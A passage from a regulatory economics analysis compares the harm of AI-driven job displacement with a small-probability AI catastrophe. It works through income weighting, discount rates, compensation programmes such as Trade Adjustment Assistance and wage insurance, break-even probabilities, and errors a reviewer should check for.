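In the last row, a death in 30 years counts for more than a death today, which probably overstates the loss. The lower rate reflects the extra value of money in a ruined economy, but people there would also have less money to spend on safety. The rate therefore suits protection against lost income better than protection against death.

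Neither version of the rate accounts for people who are never born. Freeman and Groom hold population fixed when they derive it, and the formula tracks average consumption per person. They recommend a full welfare analysis for effects more than 125 years away, but an analyst would still have to choose how to count people who might never exist.

The Treasury announced the cut in the discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent on 4 September 2026, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and promised a full response with the Budget on 28 October. The University of York reports that ministers accepted most of the review's recommendations and will revisit the rate every five years. The university's announcement does not mention the new meaning of L or the 1.5 percent rate for protection against disasters. The formal response appears with HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026), and a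 department should check it before using the lower rate. Even under the review's proposal, a department would need the Treasury's consent to use 1.5 percent for an AI safety rule and would otherwise have to use 3 percent.

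## Compensating displaced workers instead of weighting their losses

Many economists who care about displaced workers would still leave income weights out of regulatory analysis. They think an agency should choose the rule with the highest unweighted net benefits, and Congress should help the people that rule harms through taxes and transfers.

Suppose a labour rule would prevent the displacement case but cost taxpayers $60 billion. If the workers earned $50,000, the rule would pass with the 2023 American weights and fail without them. The government could let the displacement happen and repay the workers' $100 billion loss, taking $70 billion from the households that gained and $30 billion from taxpayers. Workers and households would end up where the rule would have left them, and taxpayers would save $30 billion.

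### Why redistribution by rule can distort twice

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) made an early version of this argument in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*. In their main model, a government chooses its programmes and its income tax together, and what people gain from a programme depends on their income. The government can then use the tax to adjust each income group's gain and reach whatever distribution it wants. It should therefore pick the programme with the largest total benefit and redistribute only through the tax.

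Taxes discourage work, but Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argue that redistributing through other laws discourages it just as much. If high earners pay 30 percent in tax and an inefficient rule moves another 1 percent of their income to the poor, they keep 69 cents of each extra dollar, the same as under a 31 percent tax. The rule also wastes resources in the activity it regulates.

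Their longer example is about accidents. Under an efficient rule, accidents and precautions cost each person $1,000. A second rule sets damages by income, which makes the poorest people $500 better off and those who earn $100,000 $1,000 worse off. It also leads the rich to take too much care and the poor too little. If incomes are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, the average cost rises to $1,250. If the government went back to the efficient rule, raised its income tax from 20 to 21.5 percent and increased payments to the poor, everyone would have the same living standard and the same incentive to work as under the second rule. The government would have $250 per person left over.

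The same reasoning shows that the income weights are incomplete. Hemel (2024), in *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare*, points out that OMB's 2023 formula counted the benefit of redistribution but not its effect on work. Hemel imagines one person who earns $100,000 and another who earns nothing. A 40 percent tax, with the revenue split equally between them, leaves them with $80,000 and $20,000. A clean-air rule that costs the first person $16 and is worth $4 to the second then passes OMB's weighted test, because a dollar counts about seven times as much for the poorer person.

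But the rule also makes earning $100,000 worth $20 less, as an extra tax of 0.02 percent would. In *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, Hemel (2024) uses a standard estimate of how people respond to taxes to calculate that the first person would earn $10 less and pay $4 less tax. The rule fails once both people bear their share of the lost $4 in tax. Hemel gives agencies a method for including this cost and warns that a court could strike down a rule that ignored it.

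Kaplow and Shavell's argument is compatible with an equity table showing who gains and loses, because they want the people who set taxes to have that information.

### Whether taxes and benefits adjust

The argument works best if Congress responds when a rule or a new technology changes who has what. Hemel reviews studies of how American states responded when they had to redistribute more in one area. The economist Katherine Baicker found that when Congress made states spend more on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, they cut other welfare spending by about 40 cents for each extra dollar. Baicker and Nora Gordon found that states offset about a third of the school aid that courts ordered for poorer districts. Zachary Liscow, who was OMB's chief economist in 2022 and 2023, studied the same court orders and found no such offset.

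Partial adjustment could change the ranking in the displacement case. When the workers earned $50,000, weighting adds about $129 billion to the $30 billion net loss. If later changes in taxes and benefits undid 40 percent of that addition, the total would be $107 billion, just below the catastrophe's $110 billion. But these studies are weak evidence about AI, because states cutting one kind of help after being forced to provide another does not mean Congress would create new help for people who lose their jobs.

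The American record on trade is closer to the AI case, and it is discouraging. In 1993 the Congressional Budget Office reviewed 19 forecasts of the North American Free Trade Agreement and concluded that even the largest effects on major industries would be "surprisingly small". Later research found large losses in some places. *Distributional Arguments, In Reverse* (Raskolnikov, 2020) finds that Congress made no significant adjustment for these losses or for those that followed China's entry into the World Trade Organization.

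Congress expanded the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers, in 1993. But for the lowest earners the credit rises with wages, so a pay cut reduces it, and it offers little to workers who are not raising children. Defenders of the tax argument, such as the law professor David Weisbach, reply that Congress changes the tax code constantly and often with distribution in mind. That is true, but those changes would help someone who lost a factory job in 2002 only if they reached that person.

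Revesz (2018), in *Regulation and Distribution*, adds that congressional gridlock makes the necessary adjustments unlikely. Hylland and Zeckhauser had already conceded that real governments make decisions one at a time. They advised groups with distributional goals to focus on taxes, though not necessarily to neglect other programmes.

Unweighted totals could still be right even if Congress does not respond. If taxes already balance the good done by redistributing one more dollar against the work it discourages, redistributing a little more through regulation has no net benefit. Hemel thinks an agency might reasonably defer to Congress on this, since voters elect its members to make such choices. But a tax schedule that balances income groups correctly can still leave a few people within one group with enormous losses.

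### Whether income identifies the losers

The equity table uses three income groups, and the million displaced workers belong to the lower one, which has 110 million people. If Congress took $50 billion from the households that gained and divided it equally among the lower group, each person in that group would receive about $455. The displaced workers, who lost $100,000 each, would together get less than 1 percent of the money.

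Hylland and Zeckhauser list this problem among their exceptions. An income tax can't correct differences between people with the same income, so a government that cares about equality should accept a smaller total benefit if it is spread more evenly within each income group. They also note that uneven effects expose people to risk, which the poor can bear less easily than the rich.

Raskolnikov gives an example of a loss that would not show up on a tax return. A worker loses a well-paid job and takes two worse ones, working many more hours for the same income. The worker may also lose health cover, predictable shifts and job security.

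Compensation therefore has to depend on the job loss itself. A fixed payment for a past layoff does not shrink when the worker earns more, so it discourages work less than a benefit based on income. But someone has to find the losers. Williams and Broughel say that winners rarely, if ever, compensate losers, partly because finding and paying them after every rule would cost too much.

A separate objection is that governments should not compensate at all. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1986 that private insurance and diversified savings handle the risk of legal change better, as they do other market risks, and that promising public money weakens people's reasons to prepare. This is convincing for shareholders, who can spread their savings over many companies. It is less convincing for workers, who usually depend on one occupation and can rarely buy insurance against its disappearance.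 Raskolnikov would have the government intervene where losses are large and unforeseeable and private protection is unavailable.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance and wage insurance

The main American attempt at such compensation is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which began in 1962. Workers who had lost their jobs to imports could apply for cash, retraining and help with moving. Raskolnikov describes how unreliable it was. Officials rejected every petition in the first six years. After Congress widened the programme, more than 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut its funding by three-quarters, and the approval rate fell from over 80 percent to 14 percent. TAA reached more than 280,000 workers in 2010 but only 94,000 in 2017. In the regions that Chinese competition hurt most, its payments were negligible compared with those of ordinary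 benefit programmes.

Estimates of how much TAA helped workers vary widely. A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found that participants still earned less than similar laid-off workers four years after losing their jobs, partly because they had spent time in training. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), by the economist Benjamin Hyman, estimated the programme's effect using differences in how often government investigators approved petitions. It found that workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end. Hyman's estimate is probably more reliable because it depends less on which workers chose to take part. Congress let the programme's authority to certify new groups of workers lapse in July 2022.

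TAA also included wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job. Workers aged 50 or over who found a new job paying no more than $50,000 could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for two years, up to $10,000 in total. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the following years, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The economists estimate that the programme paid for itself.

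This is a good reason to try wage insurance for AI, but the old payments were small compared with a career's losses. In the earlier example, a worker on $50,000 earns 30 percent less in the first year and 20 percent less in the second. Half the lost pay over the two years is $12,500, so the cap would limit the payment to $10,000, about a tenth of the loss in the displacement case. The faster return to work might also be harder to repeat if a million people were looking for similar jobs at once.

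Proposals for AI start from similar ideas. In September 2025, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund, paid for by AI companies, that would support workers, among other uses. In October, Anthropic published policy suggestions that included adjustment assistance for people displaced by AI. In November, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI, which would help identify displaced workers but not compensate them. An analyst should check whether any of these proposals has been enacted and funded before counting a payment from it.

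A scheme modelled on TAA would also have to establish that AI caused a particular layoff. It would miss the young people whom employers never hired, and much of the evidence of harm so far concerns them.

### The displacement case with half the loss repaid

Suppose the government repays $50 billion of the workers' $100 billion loss and charges the households that gained. The table assumes the workers earned $50,000, uses OMB's exponent of 1.4, and keeps each group's weight constant.

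| Arrangement | Workers | Gaining households | Unweighted net loss | Weighted net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | −$100 billion | +$70 billion | $30 billion | $159 billion |
| Half the loss repaid | −$50 billion | +$20 billion | $30 billion | $83 billion |
| Half repaid, with a further $10 billion lost in delivery | −$50 billion | +$10 billion | $40 billion | $86 billion |
| Whole loss repaid | $0 | −$30 billion | $30 billion | $8 billion |

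Compensation reduces the number of dollars workers lose but leaves the weight on each lost dollar at 1.76. Repaying half of their loss cuts the weighted loss from well above the catastrophe's $110 billion to well below it. Repaying about a third would make the two harms equal.

The unweighted total does not fall in any row, and it rises if administration and discouraged work use up some of the money. An analyst therefore needs weights or an equity table to show that compensation does any good. An analyst who recommended compensation as an alternative to weights, and then judged it by an unweighted total, would always reject it.

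The lower weighted figure is justified only if the workers will be paid. The hypothetical compensation in the Kaldor-Hicks test does not replace a clerk's lost income. If a bill to repay half the loss had an even chance of passing, the expected weighted loss would be $121 billion, and displacement would still rank first. If the bill passed but the scheme reached only 280,000 of the million workers, the number TAA reached in 2010, the weighted loss would be $138 billion. If every worker instead received the old wage-insurance payment of $10,000, it would be $144 billion.

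The government also has to be able to collect the money. If $20 billion of the $70 billion gain went to shareholders abroad, as in an earlier example, repaying half the workers' loss would take everything American households had gained.

### What money cannot repay

A government can compensate workers for lost earnings years later, with interest if necessary, but it cannot compensate people who have died. Revesz makes a similar point about ordinary safety rules, whose largest benefit is usually preventing early deaths. Income taxes are a poor way to compensate for lost years of life because those losses have little to do with income, on which the taxes are based.

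People can accept money in advance for bearing a small risk, and in the catastrophe case $333 would compensate each American, but nobody has offered it. Compensation after a catastrophe would not work, because the loss would be $2,200 trillion, or about $15 million for each of the 147 million survivors, and the people with the strongest claim would be dead. Making AI companies liable for damages also gives them too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because the damages would be far more than they could pay.

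This difference affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the harm. The $110 billion already includes the value of the lives lost, so raising it because the dead cannot be compensated would count those lives twice. A government can either prevent displacement or compensate workers afterwards, whichever is cheaper, but its only remedy for mass death is prevention.

Some of the harm from displacement is also irreversible. If job loss shortens workers' lives, repaying half their lost earnings cannot undo those deaths, though prompt payments might prevent some. With half the loss repaid, between two and three extra deaths per 1,000 workers would raise the weighted harm from $83 billion to the catastrophe's $110 billion.

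Money is also a poor substitute for purpose, the company of colleagues and what Revesz calls a "personal sense of usefulness or dignity". Payments to individual workers may not save a town that has lost its main employer. Revesz proposes a permanent body, drawn from several federal agencies, to help communities that lose a large share of their jobs or already suffer heavy pollution. This body could act without waiting for a new tax law, although any large programme would still need money from Congress.

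A promise to compensate workers over twenty years also requires a government and an economy able to pay. If the catastrophe would end all payments, a 1-in-20,000 chance of it reduces the expected value of a $50 billion promise by only $2.5 million, and a 1 percent chance reduces it by $500 million. Neither reduction would change the ranking, but preventing the catastrophe also protects the workers' compensation, while paying that compensation does nothing to reduce the risk.

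## Ranking the harms under every method and reporting the result

Compensation can change which harm ranks first, as can several of the analyst's other choices. The table shows the results for the two worked cases without compensation. The last column gives the break-even probability, at which the two harms would be equal.

| Method | Displacement | Catastrophe | Larger harm | Break-even probability |
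|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, workers' loss only | $100 billion | $110 billion | Catastrophe | 1 in 22,000 |
| Unweighted, net of gains to others | $30 billion | $110 billion | Catastrophe | 1 in 73,000 |
| Income weights, workers earned $50,000 | $159 billion | $110 billion | Displacement | 1 in 14,000 |
| Income weights, workers earned $100,000 | $49 billion | $110 billion | Catastrophe | 1 in 45,000 |
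| Income weights, workers earned $200,000 | $8 billion | $110 billion | Catastrophe | 1 in 290,000 |
| Welfare function, plain total | 104 | 100 | Displacement | 1 in 19,000 |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 93 | 100 | Catastrophe | 1 in 22,000 |
| Ex ante, γ = 1 | 129 | 100 | Displacement | 1 in 16,000 |
| Ex post, γ = 2 | 78 | 100 | Catastrophe | 1 in 26,000 |
| Ex ante, γ = 2 | 156 | 100 | Displacement | 1 in 13,000 |
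| Equity analysis | Losses and gains by group | Losses by group | No ranking | None |

The income weights use the exponent of 1.4 from the withdrawn 2023 guidance. The rows with welfare scores set the catastrophe at 100 because those scores are not in dollars. They also assume that the workers earned $50,000.

Displacement is the larger harm in only one of the five dollar totals, the weighted total for workers earning $50,000. It also ranks first in three of the five welfare-function rows, though by only 4 percent in the plain total. If the workers had earned $100,000, displacement would be less than half as harmful as the catastrophe under every method that accounts for income. An official who hears that displacement ranks first should therefore ask what the workers earned before asking about the method.

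Because the two cases are invented, the break-even column is more useful than the rankings. An analyst can compare its values with any estimate of the risk.

### Comparing the thresholds with published probabilities

The three income-weighted thresholds run from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 290,000, about a twentyfold range. Published probabilities vary much more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together to find out why. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent, about 170 times lower.

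Even the sceptics' figure is about 17 times the highest of the three thresholds. If such a catastrophe killed at least five-ninths of Americans, both groups would rank the harms the same way. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that their own estimates need not be accurate as long as the true risk is above some low value.

Newer forecasts come from AI models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast of four leading models in September was a 0.47 percent chance by 2030 of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of people, and a 6 percent chance by 2050. The institute's human experts gave 0.3 percent and 2 percent. The best models now match superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, but nobody can score a forecast of an event that has never happened. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

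These forecasts need a different threshold because the event is smaller. With income weights, an event that killed exactly 10 percent of Americans would outrank the displacement of workers earning $50,000 if its probability exceeded 1 in 2,500, or 0.04 percent. The forecasts for 2030 and 2050 are all well above that.

The models' forecast for the next 12 months is only a 0.01 percent chance of catastrophe, which gives an expected cost of about $40 billion. That is more than the unweighted net loss from displacement but less than the weighted loss for workers earning $50,000 or $100,000. The risk of catastrophe in a single year can therefore rank below a wave of layoffs in that year, even if the risk over a decade would rank far above it.

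At a 1 percent risk, the catastrophe has an expected cost of $22 trillion. To do as much harm after income weighting, AI would have to displace about 139 million workers earning $50,000, or roughly 85 percent of all employed Americans. The estimate of $159,000 per worker could not hold at that scale, because so many layoffs would change wages, prices and everyone's place in the income distribution. The calculation still shows that no plausible choice of income weights would reverse the ranking at that probability.

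The same is true at much lower probabilities. Suppose an analyst makes several assumptions that raise the estimated harm from displacement: the workers earned $35,000, ten more of every 1,000 die than otherwise would, and nobody receives compensation. The weighted loss is then about $393 billion before discounting the deaths, and the break-even probability is 1 in 5,600. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe is more likely than that can rank the harms without settling which weights to use.

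### Which inputs move the result most

The next table orders the inputs by how much they matter, whether the analyst is ranking the harms or the rules meant to reduce them. The last column shows the largest result divided by the smallest. Rows on displacement are calculated with income weights and worker earnings of $50,000, except where the row varies those inputs.

| Input | Range | Largest result ÷ smallest |
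|---|---|---|
| Probability of the catastrophe | 0.12 to 20 percent | 170 |
| Cut in risk from spending about $400 billion | 0.0045 to 0.5 percentage points | 110 |
| Whose deaths count | Americans only, or everyone | 25 |
| Workers' pay | $50,000 to $200,000 | 21 |
| Share of Americans killed | 10 to 100 percent | 10 |
| Exponent in the income weights | 0 to 2 | 7 |
| VSL and discount rate together | $7 million at 7 percent for ten years, to $16.5 million with no delay | 5 |
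| Version of the welfare function | The five in the first table | 2 |
| Compensation | None, or half the loss | 1.9 |
| Extra deaths after job loss | None to 10 per 1,000 workers | 1.8 |

The range for the cut in risk combines Jones's model with Shulman and Thornley's work. Shulman and Thornley use a cautious 0.1 points in their main calculation but consider 0.5 a better estimate for their package. That package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, so the range for AI alone could be different. The range has no firm lower limit, since a rule might remove none of the risk.

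With income weights and workers earning $50,000, a labour rule that prevents a tenth of the harm in the displacement case has a benefit of about $16 billion. To match that, a safety rule would have to remove about 14 percent of a 1-in-20,000 risk, but only about 0.07 percent of a 1 percent risk. An agency can therefore learn more from evidence it has about how well its safety rule works than from another study of the exponent.

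Extra deaths are at the bottom of the table because the weighted loss for workers on $50,000 is already large. They matter more when the workers were well paid, since income weights shrink the lost pay but not the deaths. About five extra deaths per 1,000 workers would make displacing workers on $100,000 as harmful as the catastrophe. For workers on $200,000, it would take between eight and nine. An effect that large seems less likely for the best-paid group, because mortality in the Pennsylvania study tended to rise more among men who lost more earnings, and $100,000 is only half a year's pay for someone on $200,000.

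The effect of compensation on the weighted harm depends on who pays for it. OMB warned in 2023 that the right weight for public money depends on its source, which an agency often cannot know. If households with incomes of $200,000 cover half the workers' loss, the weighted harm falls from $159 billion to $83 billion. If households on the median income pay instead, it falls only to about $121 billion, and displacement still ranks first. If the workers themselves earned $200,000, compensation from households with the same income does not change the weighted total.

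A small effect can change the ranking when two totals are close. At a probability of 1 in 20,000, repaying about a third of the workers' loss is enough to change it if the better-off households pay, but at 1 percent, even repaying the whole loss does not change which harm is larger. An analyst should report both how much each input moves the result and whether it changes the ranking.

### Errors a reviewer should look for

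Most of the errors in this table push the result in a predictable direction. The examples assume that the workers earned $50,000.

| Error | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting only one side of the comparison | Understates displacement | $106 billion if the analyst weights only the workers' loss, or $82 billion if only the gains to others, instead of $159 billion |
| Removing transfers before weighting | Understates displacement | $53 billion instead of $159 billion |
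| Leaving out the gains to other households | Overstates displacement | $100 billion instead of $30 billion, unweighted |
| Putting income-weighted dollars into a welfare function | Overstates poorer people's losses | A dollar counts 28 times as much at $50,000 as at $200,000, instead of 4 times |
| Applying income weights to a single VSL | Overstates deaths among low-paid workers | $21 million per death instead of $12 million |
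| Comparing one whole harm with a rule's small effect on the other | Overstates the harm counted whole | $22 trillion for a 1 percent risk, against $3 billion for a rule that prevents a tenth of the unweighted net loss from displacement |
| Choosing the exponent after seeing the answer | Favours the harm the analyst wanted to rank first | Any exponent below about 0.84 puts the catastrophe first |

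Weighting only the costs or only the benefits would wrongly reverse the ranking here, because either approach gives a total below $110 billion. The error can be even worse when the displaced workers are well paid. If they earned $200,000 and the analyst weighted only their loss, displacement would appear to produce a net gain of $45 billion.

Removing transfers is normally correct, so analysts can easily make the mistake of leaving them out of an income-weighted estimate too. OMB's 2023 guidance generally let agencies either report transfers separately or count them as both a benefit and a cost, but it required the second approach for income-weighted estimates. An analyst who multiplies the unweighted $30 billion by the workers' weight omits most of what the weights should measure, because that figure already excludes transfers.

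Double weighting is harder to notice. A welfare scale based on the logarithm of income already accounts for an extra dollar mattering less as income rises, so an analyst who first adjusts the dollars with income weights counts that effect twice. Adding priority for the worse off does not count this effect again. A reviewer can find double weighting by tracing one dollar from a worker earning $50,000 through the whole calculation.

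An analyst can weight deaths by accident if a spreadsheet applies the same multiplier to every benefit. In a population of three equal groups with incomes of $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000, this lowers the catastrophe's cost to about $98 billion and raises the cost of any deaths among the displaced workers. In a population with more low earners, the catastrophe's cost could rise instead.

If the workers earned $50,000, a reviewer should question an exponent of 0.8, because nearly all the British estimates are higher and the choice decides the ranking. If they earned $100,000, the exponent would not affect the ranking, so an analyst would gain nothing by choosing it after seeing the totals. The best protection against such a choice is a dated plan that sets the main exponent and the alternatives before anyone calculates the totals.

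Reviewers should also check which event each probability describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's September article reports Dario Amodei's estimate as a 25 percent chance of human extinction, but his own description of the risk could include events that kill few people.

Thresholds that combine deaths and money raise a similar problem. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss could make an outcome catastrophic. Treating those two thresholds as equivalent would value a death at $100,000, the same as one displaced worker's loss. The institute's automated forecasts treat 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion of damage, or $2.2 million per death. Neither figure is a substitute for the $12 million VSL, and an analyst who multiplied the Delphi probabilities by a million deaths would count many purely financial disasters as if each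 had killed a million people.

### Writing the summary

Many officials will read only the summary of an analysis. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson (2025) observes that regulatory analyses are hard to follow even for people with long experience writing them. She recommends templates, training in clear writing, technical editors and enough time for review before publication.

Robinson also asks agencies to be consistent about what they call a cost and what they call a benefit, because the choice can change a benefit-cost ratio considerably. Suppose a rule that costs $10 billion prevents the displacement case. If the analyst counts the $70 billion that other households would have gained as a cost, benefits are $100 billion and costs are $80 billion, a ratio of 1.25. If the analyst subtracts the $70 billion from the benefits instead, the ratio is 3. Robinson would put an offsetting effect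 in the same category as the effect it offsets, which gives the ratio of 3. Net benefits are $20 billion either way, so it is safer to report only net benefits in a summary.

Under the 2003 Circular A-4, an American agency can offer weighted figures only as a supplement, so the unweighted result should come first. The 2023 version also asked agencies that used weights to show each group's gains and losses in undiscounted dollars, which is still a useful addition. For the two worked cases, a summary could read:

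> A 1-in-20,000 chance of an event that kills 183 million Americans is a larger harm than the displacement of one million workers, unless the workers earn less than about $63,000 and the decision-maker accepts income weights. Removing that chance would be worth $110 billion with or without weights, because the agency values every life equally. Without weights, preventing the displacement would bring a net benefit of $30 billion, because the workers would avoid losing $100 billion but households with incomes of about $200,000 would miss gains of $70 billion. With weights, the net benefit would be $159 billion if the workers earn $50,000, $49 billion if they earn $100,000 and $8 billion if they earn $200,000. The agency chose the exponent of 1.4 for the weights before calculating these results. It has no reliable estimate of the probability of the catastrophe. If the probability is above 1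 in 14,000, the catastrophe is the larger harm in all of these comparisons, and if it is below 1 in 290,000, displacement is. These figures leave out the cost of either rule, deaths abroad and any deaths caused by job loss. Each extra death per 1,000 displaced workers would add as much as $12 billion to the harm from displacement. The figures also assume that each rule would work completely, and the agency's evidence on how much of each harm a real rule would prevent should count for more in the decision than the ranking.
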